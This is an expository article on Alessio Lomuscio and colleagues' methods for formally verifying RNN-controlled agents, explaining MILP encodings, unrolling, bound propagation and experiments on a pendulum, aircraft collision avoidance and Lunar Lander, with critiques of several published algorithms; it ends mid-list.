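# Alessio Lomuscio's work on verifying recurrent neural networks and the agents they control

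## Modelling the agent, its environment and the property to check

A recurrent neural network (RNN) has a memory called the hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and uses in the next. A feed-forward network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current input. When an RNN controls an agent, such as a robot or a program that balances a pendulum, each action can depend on everything the agent has observed since it started. Alessio Lomuscio, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his co-authors have developed formal verification methods that either prove that such an agent satisfies a stated property in its environment or return a run that violates it. A proof covers every permitted starting position, of which there are usually infinitely many, whereas a test covers only one run at a time.

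Agents need memory when they cannot see their whole situation at once. In an interview with his research group, SAIL (2023), co-author Mehran Hosseini gave the typical example of a moon rover, which has to remember its past actions and observations in unfamiliar surroundings. He added that verification did not yet scale to systems that complex.

Memory also makes the proof harder. If the agent is a feed-forward network, the current state of the environment determines the agent's next action, so a verifier can work with that state alone. An RNN agent can act differently in the same environment state on two runs, because its memory may differ. The verifier therefore has to track the hidden state too, but the hidden states that can occur aren't known in advance, since they depend on the runs it is examining.

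### The line of work

Lomuscio came to neural networks from model checking, which automatically and exhaustively tests whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. With Qu and Raimondi he built MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents. Older tools such as MCMAS check agents that people wrote as programs, and they could not check neural agents, whose behaviour depends on weights learned in training. Lomuscio holds a Royal Academy of Engineering chair in emerging technologies, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded part of his work on neural networks through its Assured Autonomy programme.

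The first step was to analyse a network on its own. In *An Approach to Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward ReLU Neural Networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) asked whether any input from one set can make a feed-forward network produce an output in another. They encoded the question as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints over real and whole-number variables. A solver then either finds a solution or shows that none exists. The encoding is exact for networks that use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), because its two straight pieces can be expressed with linear constraints and one yes/no variable.

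Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, then put the feed-forward network in a closed loop, where each action changes the state that the agent observes next. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, replaced that network with an RNN. They knew of no earlier method for verifying RNNs or agents that run on them. In their test case, the pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and angular velocity, and the memory of the agent that balances it adds 16 hidden units.

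In 2020, *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues) introduced uncertain environments, in which one state and action can lead to any of several next states, but only for agents without memory. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) covered agents with RNNs in such environments. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended the method to multiple agents and to all of linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about the order of events in time.

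### What the user writes down

The 2019 model has few parts, and the later papers keep most of them. The user supplies:

- the environment's states, each of them a list of real numbers;
- an observation function, which maps a state to what the agent sees of it (the whole state, or only a part);
- a transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state;
- the set of initial states;
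- the RNN, already trained, with its weights fixed.

Together these make up an agent-environment system. At each step t the RNN receives an observation x_t and updates its hidden state:

h_t = ReLU(W_hh h_(t-1) + W_ih x_t)

The matrix W_ih holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, and W_hh holds the weights from the hidden units back to themselves. The hidden state starts at zero. A third matrix and another ReLU turn the hidden state h_t into the action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent observes it, updates its hidden state and acts again.

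A system small enough to work by hand shows all of this. The environment has a single number x, which the agent observes in full, and the next value is

x' = 0.5x - 0.3a

When the action a is 0, x halves at every step, and a positive a pushes it down. The agent has one hidden unit, with h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t), and its action is a = h_t. The hidden state h starts at 0, and x may start anywhere in [-1, 1]. From x = 1, the run goes as follows.

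| Step | x now | Old memory | New memory, also the action | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(0 + 1) = 1 | 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | ReLU(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.7 | 0.1 - 0.21 = -0.11 |
| 3 | -0.11 | 0.7 | ReLU(0.35 - 0.11) = 0.24 | -0.055 - 0.072 = -0.127 |
| 4 | -0.127 | 0.24 | ReLU(0.12 - 0.127) = 0 | -0.0635 |

At step 3 the agent pushes x further down although x is already below zero, because its memory still reflects the earlier high readings. The memory does not fade enough for the ReLU to cut the action to zero until step 4. The second row shows the difficulty for a verifier, since x = 0.2 leads to -0.11 there but to 0.1 - 0.06 = 0.04 in a run that starts at 0.2 with an empty memory.

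### The property language

Akintunde and colleagues give two forms of property in the 2019 paper. The first, X^k C, means that C holds after k time steps. The second, C1 U≤k C2, means that C2 holds within k steps and C1 holds at every step until then. Each C is a comparison between state variables and numbers, or several such comparisons joined by "or". In their example of a cart on a track of length 100, X^5(x0 ≤ 10) means that after five steps the cart is at most 10 from the start of the track. A system satisfies a property only if every run from every initial state satisfies it.

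Both forms are bounded properties, which concern a fixed number of steps. An example for the small system is "after 3 steps x is at least -0.13". The 2019 language cannot express unbounded properties, which concern runs of any length, such as "x always stays below 1.5". Hosseini and Lomuscio added "always" four years later.

The language also does not allow one temporal form inside another, so a user cannot ask whether the cart will, within five steps, reach a point from which it stays near the start for three more. It forbids "and" between comparisons as well, because the procedure searches for a violation by negating C and passing the result to the solver. Negating "A or B" gives "not A, and not B", which is a list of linear constraints, whereas negating "A and B" gives "not A, or not B", which is not.

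This ban matters little for the first form. To show that x lies between -0.2 and 0.2 after three steps, the user can check the lower and upper limits separately, and if every run passes both checks, then every run lies in between. The ban matters more for the second form when the target contains an "and". Suppose the pendulum should, within ten steps, be both near the vertical and nearly still. Two separate checks could succeed on a run that is upright but fast at step 4 and slow but tilted at step 9, even if it never meets both conditions at once. The restriction came from the 2019 procedure, not from MILP, which can encode an "or" with a yes/no variable. The 2023 language allows "and" and "not" between comparisons.

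A verification method is sound if its answer "the property holds" is always right for the model it was given, and complete if it proves every property that holds, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that never answers "holds" is sound and one that always does is complete. Akintunde and colleagues prove that their procedure is both, meaning that it returns True exactly when the system satisfies the bounded property. But soundness only guarantees that the answer is right for the model. Whether it is also right for the pendulum depends on how the user obtained the model.

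### When the environment is not linear

MILP solvers accept only linear constraints over real and integer variables, so the method needs a linearly definable environment, meaning one whose transition function can be written with such constraints. The function need not be linear overall. It can be any piecewise-linear function, and it can use maxima, minima, absolute values and if-then rules. The 2018 paper gives the example of a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track of length 10, which the agent pushes with a force a for one second. The position p and velocity u become p + u + a/2 and u + a, and if the cart would run past an end of the track, it stops there. When an environment is linearly definable, the proof applies to its actual equations.

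The pendulum's dynamics, by contrast, are not piecewise linear, because they include a sine. With the constants in the 2018 paper, the angular velocity changes in one step by 0.75 sin θ + 0.15a, where θ is the angle and a is the agent's torque. Akintunde and colleagues therefore trained ReLU networks to approximate the sine and cosine and built a substitute environment from them. The 2019 paper used the same approach for its RNN agent. In these cases, the solver's proof applies to the agent together with the substitute environment.

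They defend the substitute on the grounds that, by the universal approximation theorem, some feed-forward network can approximate any given continuous function to any desired precision. The later papers repeat this argument, and Hosseini and colleagues even call the assumption of linearity "insignificant".

The theorem correctly establishes that a good network exists, but a verdict about the true pendulum depends on how accurate the trained network is, which the theorem does not establish. The 2018 definition of an approximate environment does not settle this either. It requires the error to stay below some ε under an error measure of the user's choice, and the example given is the average error over a representative sample. An average is a poor fit for verification because the solver searches all states for the worst one, and a network with a tiny average error can still be far off in a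 small region where the sample had few points. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper reports an error figure for its pendulum, and the 2025 paper, which again replaces trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear ones, gives no error bound in its account of the experiments.

Errors also carry over from one step to the next, and the 2018 paper says that more steps require a finer approximation. In the model of the small system, x is at least -0.13 after three steps from every start. A start of 1 leads to -0.127, and smaller positive starts give the same run scaled down. From a negative start the agent never acts, so x halves three times and ends no lower than -0.125. If the true environment lands 0.01 lower than the model at every step, the run from 1 becomes 0.19, -0.122, -0.1379, and the property is false. A sound and complete method would still answer True, because the property holds in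 the model.

The remedy is to include the error in the model. If the true next state is known to lie within 0.01 of 0.5x - 0.3a, the user can let the model move to any point in that range. The model then has every behaviour of the true system and some extra ones, which makes it an over-approximation. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, explain that a property that holds in the larger model also holds in the original. In the widened version of the small system, "at least -0.13" fails, as it should, but "at least -0.15" holds. The worst start is now -1, from which x can go to -0.51, then -0.265, then -0.1425. The -0.15 bound therefore holds in any real environment that stays within the 0.01 error.

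OVERT, an algorithm that Sidrane, Maleki, Irfan and Kochenderfer published in 2022 for neural controllers in nonlinear systems, takes this approach. Hosseini and Lomuscio cite it among earlier work on closed loops. It can raise false alarms, since a run that breaks the property may be one of the extra behaviours. The user can easily detect a false alarm by starting the true simulator from the same state, letting the agent act, and seeing whether the violation recurs. The same check works for counterexamples in the pendulum papers, which are therefore easier to trust than the proofs, since a wrong "True" gives the user no run to replay.

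For a pendulum, the missing error bound would not be hard to supply. Straight lines joining points d radians apart on a sine curve miss the curve by at most d²/8. Spacing the points 0.1 radians apart keeps the error to at most 0.00125, which shifts the angular velocity by less than 0.001 in one step. A full turn then takes 63 pieces, and the solver has to choose among them at every step, so greater precision takes more computing time. A user who needs a guarantee about the physical system can therefore add the bound that these papers omit.

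*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the 2020 work, avoids trained substitutes. Its main case is an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the constraints encode the aircraft's motion directly. The model simplifies the pilot's choices, however. After the advisory "do not descend", a pilot may choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity, but the model allows only g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. It therefore has fewer behaviours than the situation it describes, which makes it an under-approximation. A proof of safety for pilots who pick one of these three values does not necessarily cover those who pick a value in between, because a slightly different climb rate can lead the network to issue a different advisory at the next step.

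## Checking a fixed number of steps by unrolling the network

To check that C holds after k steps, the 2019 procedure uses a MILP solver to search for a k-step run that ends with C false. Akintunde and colleagues first rewrite the RNN as a feed-forward network, then encode that network and add constraints for the environment and for C being false at the end. If the solver finds no such run, C holds after k steps.

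### Replacing memory with layers

An RNN applies the same weights at every step, so one can unroll a run of n steps into a chain of n layers, each of which receives the hidden state from the layer before. In the small system from the previous section, the agent's second action is ReLU(0.5 ReLU(x_1) + x_2), a memoryless function of its first two observations, x_1 and x_2.

A feed-forward network takes in all its inputs at the first layer, however, while the RNN uses x_2 only at the second step. The unrolled network therefore has to carry each later observation forward until its turn comes. Akintunde and colleagues give two ways to do this:

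- **Input on Start** multiplies every observation by the input weights W_ih in the first layer and carries the results forward.
- **Input on Demand** carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each by W_ih only when the network needs it.

The pendulum agent has 16 hidden units, so an observation waiting to be used takes up 16 places in each layer under Input on Start, but only one place per number in the observation under Input on Demand.

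Both networks compute the same action as the RNN on any n inputs. The first layer produces h_1. If layer t-1 produces h_(t-1), then layer t adds W_hh h_(t-1) to W_ih x_t and applies ReLU, just as the RNN does to compute h_t. The multiplication by W_ih can happen in layer t or earlier, provided that no other operation alters the observation before layer t uses it.

The printed definitions don't quite guarantee that condition. They allow only ReLU units in hidden layers, and a ReLU unit would turn a waiting value of -0.11 into 0. At step 3 of the small system's run from x = 1, the new memory should be ReLU(0.35 - 0.11) = 0.24, but with the observation set to 0 it would be 0.35. Leaving out the ReLU in units that only carry values forward fixes this. Akintunde and colleagues evidently intend this, since they describe these values as passing through unchanged.

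### Encoding each ReLU

Suppose a unit has the weighted input z and the output y = ReLU(z). The encoding gives it a yes/no variable δ, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, and four constraints:

- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z + M(1 - δ)
- y ≤ Mδ

M is a constant at least as large as the size of any z that can occur. When δ = 1, the first and third constraints force y to equal z. When δ = 0, the second and fourth force y to be 0, and the first then requires z to be at most 0, so the solver can't switch off a unit whose input is positive. (The papers give δ the opposite meaning, which makes no difference to the method.)

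If M is too small, the constraints exclude real runs. In the small system, the first unit's input is the starting value x_1, which lies between -1 and 1, so M = 1 is enough. With M = 0.5, no value of y satisfies the constraints when x_1 is below -0.5 or above 0.5. The lowest value of x after two steps then appears to be -0.125, although a start of -1 leads to -0.25. The solver would therefore "prove" the false claim that x is at least -0.2 after two steps.

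If M is much too large, the proof still works in theory, but the problem is harder to solve. MILP solvers usually start with an easy version of the problem, in which δ can take any value between 0 and 1, and then split it into cases where necessary. For z = -1, this relaxed problem correctly forces y to 0 when M = 1, but allows y to be as high as 49.5 when M = 100. The solver then has to split the problem into more cases before it can rule anything out.

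A huge M can also produce false alarms. By default, Gurobi, the commercial solver used in these experiments, accepts a δ of 0.00001 as 0. With M = 100,000, a supposedly inactive unit can then have an output of 1. In the small system, this would permit a run from -1 to -0.8 to -0.7, which the real agent can't produce. It is therefore best to give each unit its own M, only slightly above the largest input the unit can receive.

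### Searching for a violation

The full problem for two steps of the small system, with x_3 as the value after the second step, is:

- -1 ≤ x_1 ≤ 1
- h_1 = ReLU(x_1), encoded with δ_1
- x_2 = 0.5x_1 - 0.3h_1
- h_2 = ReLU(0.5h_1 + x_2), encoded with δ_2
- x_3 = 0.5x_2 - 0.3h_2

To check "x ≥ -0.2 after 2 steps", the procedure adds the opposite, x_3 < -0.2, as a constraint. Two yes/no variables give four cases, each an ordinary linear problem.

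| δ_1 | δ_2 | Possible starts | x after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | -0.11x_1, so -0.11 to 0 |
| 1 | 0 | only 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | only 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | -1 to 0 | 0.25x_1, so -0.25 to 0 |

The reachable set, the set of states the system can be in after two steps, is therefore [-0.25, 0]. The last row contains a violation, where x = -1 leads to -0.5 and then to -0.25. The solver returns this run and the property fails. If the property is "x ≥ -0.3 after 2 steps" instead, no row contains a violation and the procedure returns True.

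The number of cases doubles with each additional ReLU, although a solver can often discard many at once. In slides for a 2019 workshop, Akintunde and colleagues state that checking bounded properties is coNP-complete. This means a violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of proving that none exists takes exponentially long in the worst case.

For the form C1 U≤k C2 (C2 holds within k steps, and C1 holds until then), the procedure checks the system at each step and keeps only the runs that have not yet reached C2. If none remain, it returns True. If any remaining run violates C1, it returns False. Otherwise it adds another step and checks again. If some run has still not reached C2 at the last check, it returns False.

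An example property is that the small system reaches x ≤ 0.1 within two steps, with x ≥ 0 until then. Runs that start at 0.1 or below meet the target immediately. The others move to 0.2x_1 in the first step, which meets the target unless x_1 is above 0.5. The remaining runs move to -0.11x_1 in the second step, which is below zero, so they also meet the target and the answer is True.

This took three checks, at the start and after each step, but only two transitions. The published algorithm overlooks the difference. Both of its loops run from n = 0 "until k", and neither reading of "until" is right for both forms of property:

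- "After k steps" needs k transitions, so n should run from 0 to k-1.
- "Within k steps" needs k+1 checks, so n should run from 0 to k, with a transition between one check and the next.

If both loops include k, the procedure tests "x ≥ -0.2 after 2 steps" after three steps instead of two. At that point x is never below -0.127, so the procedure wrongly returns True. If both exclude k, the procedure stops the "within two steps" example after two checks, when some runs are still above 0.1, and wrongly returns False. The unrolling at index n also needs length n+1, because the agent has made n+1 observations by then. The mistake may be only in the printed algorithm, because the software's published counterexample for three steps contains three transitions.

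### The pendulum experiment

Akintunde and colleagues implemented the procedure in a tool called RNSVerify, which builds the constraints and passes them to Gurobi. They tested it on Pendulum-v0, a simulated pendulum from OpenAI's Gym collection of control tasks. They trained the agent by Q-learning, in which the network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The agent could apply a force of -1 or 1 and chose the one with the higher estimate.

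The pendulum started between 0 and π/64 radians to the right of vertical, either still or moving further right with an angular velocity of up to 0.3. The property was that after n steps the pendulum would be no more than ε to the left of vertical. They checked this for four values of ε and every n from 1 to 8, using both unrollings.

For n = 3 and ε = π/70, about 0.045 radians, the tool found a run that reveals a real flaw in the agent. The pendulum starts upright and motionless, the agent applies a force of -1 three times, and the pendulum ends at an angle of -0.046 with a velocity of -0.472. The first push is reasonable because the agent has no option to do nothing, but the next two drive the pendulum further in the direction it is already falling.

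This experiment used a trained approximation of the environment, but the result also holds under the true equations, which Akintunde and colleagues give in the 2018 paper, if the agent applies the same forces. With those equations, three pushes of -1 from the same start lead to an angle of -0.0464 and a velocity of -0.4727. The only unconfirmed step is whether the agent would choose those forces in the true simulator, where its observations differ slightly.

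The same equations also show that the True verdicts establish little. Of the permitted starting states, upright and motionless is closest to falling left, and -1 is the strongest push to the left, so no agent limited to these forces can move the pendulum further left than one that starts there and pushes with -1 at every step. The table gives the first step at which such an agent breaks the property, along with solving times for Input on Demand.

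| ε | First step at which constant pushing breaks the property | Time one step earlier | Time at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/10 | 8 | 31.93 s | 0.689 s |
| π/30 | 5 | 5.359 s | 0.293 s |
| π/50 | 4 | 6.092 s | 0.182 s |
| π/70 | 3 | 0.253 s | 0.125 s |

Before these steps, the property holds for every possible agent. That accounts for 16 of the 32 combinations of n and ε. In the other 16, Input on Demand never takes longer than 0.703 seconds, and the sudden drop in time suggests that the solver quickly found the agent failing in all of them. If so, every proof in the experiment follows from the limits on the force, regardless of what the agent learned. The property is also one-sided, so an agent that always pushed right would pass every check. The experiment shows that the procedure can find faults in an RNN agent, but it isn't a good test of whether the procedure can prove that a competent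 agent is safe.

This also affects the comparison between the unrollings. The most striking difference is at n = 8 and ε = π/10, where Input on Start takes 693.2 seconds and Input on Demand takes 0.689. But the property probably fails there, and the time a solver needs to find one violation depends heavily on where it searches first. At n = 7, where the solver has to prove that no violation exists, the times are 54.30 and 31.93 seconds.

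In the results Akintunde and colleagues report, Input on Demand is faster in 25 of the 32 cases, equally fast in two and slower in five, though they write that it performs better in all cases. The five slower cases all involve two or three steps, and the largest gap is 0.3 seconds, so their preference for Input on Demand is still reasonable.

### Why the problem grows so fast

At eight steps, the MILP has 11,130 variables under Input on Start and 4,970 under Input on Demand, compared with 273 for either at one step. Both counts grow as the cube of the number of steps, because taking differences between successive counts three times always gives the same number, 64 for Input on Start and 12 for Input on Demand, as it does for any cubic formula.

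This happens because the procedure adds a complete new unrolling at every step. To compute the third action, it builds a network that computes h_1 and h_2 again, although the constraints for the second action already contain both. An unrolling of length n has n layers and carries up to n-1 waiting observations, so its size grows roughly as n². The total size of the unrollings of lengths 1 to n therefore grows as n³. Input on Demand carries less per observation, so the total is smaller, but it still grows as n³.

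Agents without memory avoid this problem. In the 2018 experiments, which used a different network, Akintunde and colleagues needed about 973 variables for each step, regardless of how many came before it.

Each pendulum step lasts 0.05 seconds, so eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds. If the pattern continued, a full second would take 114,862 variables with Input on Start and 33,542 with Input on Demand. The 2019 paper says the tool "scales well with the number of steps", but the workshop slides report that performance degrades on longer runs. The slides are closer to the truth. Hosseini and Lomuscio later gave the growth in variables as a reason to replace unrolling with an encoding that reuses the hidden state.

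### Errors from rounding

The proof that the procedure is sound and complete assumes exact real numbers, but Gurobi computes with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. It also accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to a small tolerance, normally 0.000001. The procedure can therefore give a wrong verdict when the property holds or fails by a very small margin.

The small system has such a case. "x ≥ -0.25 after 2 steps" is true, with equality when the system starts at -1. Its negation is x_3 < -0.25, but MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities. If the user writes x_3 ≤ -0.25, the solver returns the run from -1 as a violation, although it isn't one. Changing the bound to x_3 ≤ -0.250001 may remove the false alarm, but in another system it could make the solver miss a violation smaller than a millionth.

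Lomuscio and Maganti had warned in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* that rounding could make an unsafe network appear safe. They let each layer's constraints be off by a small amount and had the solver minimise the total, which could be at most 0.000001, or 0.0001 for problems with yes/no inputs. This makes the method less likely to miss a real violation and more likely to report one that isn't there, which is the safer error. The encoding in the 2018 paper, which RNSVerify uses, omits this allowance. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge there that rounding could in theory give invalid results and say that they met no such problems, but this is weak reassurance because a wrong True is so hard to notice.

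In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 cases in which a network provably gives the same classification for every input within a certain distance of a starting point, and ran five leading verifiers on them. Several verifiers reported violations that could not exist, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Some of the errors appeared when the distance was 99.9% of the largest at which the classification holds. That largest distance came from a MILP calculation, so the expected answer in those cases also relies on a solver's arithmetic.

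In a separate test on networks that were not robust, they found that a popular verifier classified some of them as robust, which is the more dangerous mistake. A bug in how the verifier handled "or" between output constraints caused the error, and its developers have since fixed the bug. The five verifiers tested did not include RNSVerify, and the tests involved single predictions, not agents acting over time. But they do show that proving an algorithm correct doesn't guarantee that the program implementing it is correct.

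The agent's own software rounds as well. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^17 + 1 - 10^17 comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right, and as 1 if it subtracts first. A network with very large weights can therefore behave differently from its exact equations, and even produce different results on two machines that add in different orders. An RNN's memory also carries the error from one step into the next. In the small system, the recurrent weight of 0.5 halves the carried-over error, but larger recurrent weights can amplify it.

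One answer is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Existing tools are not ready for this, according to the results in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Eight program verifiers each attempted 912 tasks. Without added models of the mathematical functions, they answered correctly in 11% of attempts and incorrectly in 3%. The rest were inconclusive, mostly because the tool ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error or returned "unknown".

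An easier precaution is to check the margin by which a property holds. In the small system, "x ≥ -0.3 after 2 steps" holds by 0.05, so an error of a few millionths in the final value can't change the result. The pendulum's guaranteed True verdicts also have ample margins. The smallest is at n = 3 and ε = π/50, where even constant pushing leaves the pendulum 0.016 radians short of the limit, more than ten thousand times the solver's usual tolerance.

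## Checking more steps, in uncertain environments, with a smaller encoding

In a non-deterministic environment, the transition function returns a set of possible next states, and a run can continue with any of them. For example, wind can push a lander off course, and two pilots can react differently to the same warning. The model assigns no probabilities to these states, so a one-in-a-million gust counts as much as an ordinary one.

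Suppose each step of the small system can add an error w of up to 0.05 in either direction:

x' = 0.5x - 0.3a + w, with -0.05 ≤ w ≤ 0.05

Without the error, the lowest possible x after two steps was -0.25, reached from a start of -1. The error lets x go from -1 to -0.55 and then to -0.325, so the property "x ≥ -0.3 after 2 steps" no longer holds. A counterexample must now list the errors as well as the start, because a run from -1 without errors still satisfies the property.

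### Branching runs

In the 2020 paper, Akintunde and colleagues studied agents without memory in environments where each state and action has finitely many successors. The possible runs form a tree, so properties can refer to every branch or to some branch. In the small system with errors of only -0.05, 0 or 0.05, it is false that x ≥ -0.3 after 2 steps on every branch, but true that, whatever the first error is, some second error leaves x at -0.3 or above. Even from -0.55, an error of 0.05 brings x to -0.225.

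Mixing the two kinds of claim makes checking harder. Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking bounded branching properties is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. As an upper bound, they prove that the problem is in coNEXPTIME, so every violation has evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. Checking bounded safety, which says that every branch stays safe for k steps, is only coNP-complete, because one starting state and one sequence of outcomes are enough to show a violation. Checking bounded properties without uncertainty is also coNP-complete.

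They tested two encodings on the aircraft collision-avoidance system, where the pilot has three possible accelerations at each step. The first puts everything into one MILP and uses yes/no variables to choose the accelerations. The second creates a separate MILP for each sequence of accelerations, which makes 3^6 = 729 problems at six steps. The other aircraft starts about 130 ft below, and the property to check is that the two are more than 100 ft apart vertically after k seconds.

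With an initial descent rate of 19.5 ft/s, the property holds at every step from 1 to 6. At six steps, solving the separate problems took 2,174 seconds one after another and 797 seconds on eight parallel workers, while the single MILP had already hit the two-hour limit at four steps. Solving separate problems can also find violations faster. With an initial descent rate of 28.5 ft/s, the single MILP took 751 seconds to find a violation at five steps, while the separate problems took 2.2 seconds because the first one already contained a violation.

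One counterexample shows how much the pilot's choice of acceleration can matter. The pilot starts in a descent of 22.5 ft/s, the network advises a climb three times, the pilot accelerates at g/4 each time, and the aircraft end up 97.7 ft apart. By the model's equations, accelerating at g/3 under the same advice would have left them about 110 ft apart.

In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio dropped the requirement of finitely many successors and gave the agent a memory. Their transition function can return any set that linear constraints describe, such as the whole interval of errors in the small system. The MILP then needs one extra real variable, w, at each step, and the solver searches for its worst value. This would also cover every acceleration that the pilot may choose, not just three. But their language can express only claims about all runs, so it can't express "some second error leaves x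 at -0.3 or above".

### One copy of the network per step

Hosseini and Lomuscio also changed the encoding. Unrolling recomputes the whole memory for every action, so the problem grows as the cube of the number of steps. They instead keep the hidden state as a variable in the MILP. Each step then adds one copy of the network, which takes the previous hidden state as input and produces the next.

The two-step problem in the previous section already used this shorter form. Strict unrolling would have encoded h_1 twice, once for each action. Over ten steps, the recursive encoding has ten ReLUs, while strict unrolling has 55 because it encodes h_1 ten times, h_2 nine times and so on. The 55 doesn't include any ReLUs used to hold observations until they are needed.

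The size of the problem grows linearly with the number of steps, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially. An agent with 64 hidden units has 640 ReLUs over ten steps, and each may need a yes/no variable.

The 2023 paper is a three-page extended abstract without experiments. Its printed algorithm for "C holds after k steps" mistakenly starts from the states that satisfy C instead of the initial states, so it can return True for a false claim. For example, without errors, the claim that x lies between -0.2 and 0.2 after two steps is false, because -1 leads to -0.25. The printed algorithm never considers -1. It starts from [-0.2, 0.2], and every run from there stays in that range, so it returns True. The 2025 version correctly starts from the initial states and initial memory.

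### Using bounds before the solver

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues extended the recursive encoding to several agents, each with its own observations and memory. The next state of the environment depends on all the agents' actions, and each step adds one copy of each agent's network. The researchers also added a faster check that runs before the MILP solver.

This check, called bound propagation through time, carries a lower and an upper limit for every number from one step to the next. In the small system without errors, simple interval arithmetic gives these limits:

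| | Memory h | State x | True range of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | [-1, 1] | [-1, 1] |
| After step 1 | [0, 1] | [-0.8, 0.5] | [-0.5, 0.2] |
| After step 2 | [0, 1] | [-0.7, 0.25] | [-0.25, 0] |

The limit of -0.8 comes from combining x = -1 with h = 1, but h is 1 only if x was 1. Because the intervals include such impossible combinations, they are too loose to show whether x ≥ -0.3 after two steps, though they do prove x ≥ -0.75. The check returns True or Unknown, never False, because a state within the limits may not be reachable.

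The computed limits can also move further from the true values with each step. In an example from the 2025 paper, a small RNN always outputs 0, but the computed upper limit on its output rises by 1 at every step. The check proves that the output is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three.

Linear bounds are tighter. Between -1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 and meets it at both ends. Carrying such lines through both steps of the small system gives x_3 ≥ 0.07x_1 - 0.18. The lowest value of the right-hand side is -0.25, which is exact, so linear bounds prove the property without a solver. The algorithm published by Hosseini and colleagues allows linear bounds, but it passes only the numerical limits from one step to the next. It therefore loses the connection between x and h and gives about -0.34, which is too low. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network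 Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the same step-by-step use of bounds for controllers in a loop. This method takes little compute, and the resulting set always contains every reachable state.

The last line of the printed algorithm needs a correction too. To check a constraint such as c_1x + c_2y ≤ d, it inserts all the lower limits, then all the upper limits, and returns True if both results are at most d. This fails when the coefficients have different signs. If x and y both lie in [0, 1], x - y is 0 in both tests, so the algorithm would return True for x - y ≤ 0.5, even though x - y is 1 when x = 1 and y = 0. The correct test uses the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one. The mistake doesn't affect the Lunar Lander experiment below, because the property there concerns a single variable.

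When the bounds don't settle the question, they can still simplify the MILP. If they show that a ReLU's input is never negative, the output equals the input, and if the input is never positive, the output is 0. Either way, the ReLU no longer needs a yes/no variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

With starting values between -1 and 1, the method can't establish that either ReLU in the two-step problem is always active or always inactive. With starting values between 0.5 and 1, the first ReLU has an input of at least 0.5, and intervals show that the second has an input of at least 0.2. Both are therefore always active, and the problem becomes linear, with the solution x_3 = -0.11x_1. So the method helps most when the set of starting values is small, or when the user divides a large set into parts.

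### The Lunar Lander experiment

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that lands between two flags in uncertain wind. The agent has two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The property is that after t steps the lander's tilt is less than ε in either direction, and each check had a limit of 10,000 seconds. For ε = π/30, or 6 degrees, the times in seconds were:

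| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | With bounds and adaptive splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the recursive encoding, which is 111 times faster than unrolling at five steps. The 2025 additions improve on it by much less. Hosseini and colleagues write that adaptive splitting gives a speed-up of "around an order of magnitude" at larger numbers of steps, but their figures show 3.5 to 4 times at ten steps and 1.3 to 1.7 times between four and eight. The speed-up over the 2023 method reaches ten times or more only in the first three steps, where bounds alone are enough to decide the result.

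The results for three steps are hard to explain. Bounds alone prove that the tilt is below π/30, in 0.2 seconds. The same bounds must also prove the weaker claims for π/20 and π/10, because the bounds do not depend on ε. Yet the reported times for those claims are 14.1 and 14.5 seconds, and both needed the solver. Either the table contains an error or the three runs differed in a way the paper does not mention.

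Going from five to ten steps roughly doubles the number of variables, but verification time rises 18-fold for the recursive encoding and eightfold for the 2025 method. Lunar Lander normally runs at 50 steps per second, so ten steps cover 0.2 seconds of flight. Checking them can expose an immediate fault, but 0.2 seconds is much too short to show that the craft lands safely.

### Two and four agents

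The multi-agent test used Simple Spread, in which agents move on a plane and try to cover landmarks without colliding. Hosseini and colleagues tried two agents with two landmarks and four agents with four. Each agent has two recurrent layers of eight units, so four agents together have as many hidden units as the Lunar Lander agent. The agents may start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2.

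The properties concern whether the first agent comes within 0.1 of a landmark, and they put one time claim inside another, which the 2019 language did not allow:

- **Staying:** within t steps, the agent reaches a landmark and remains near one for t more steps.
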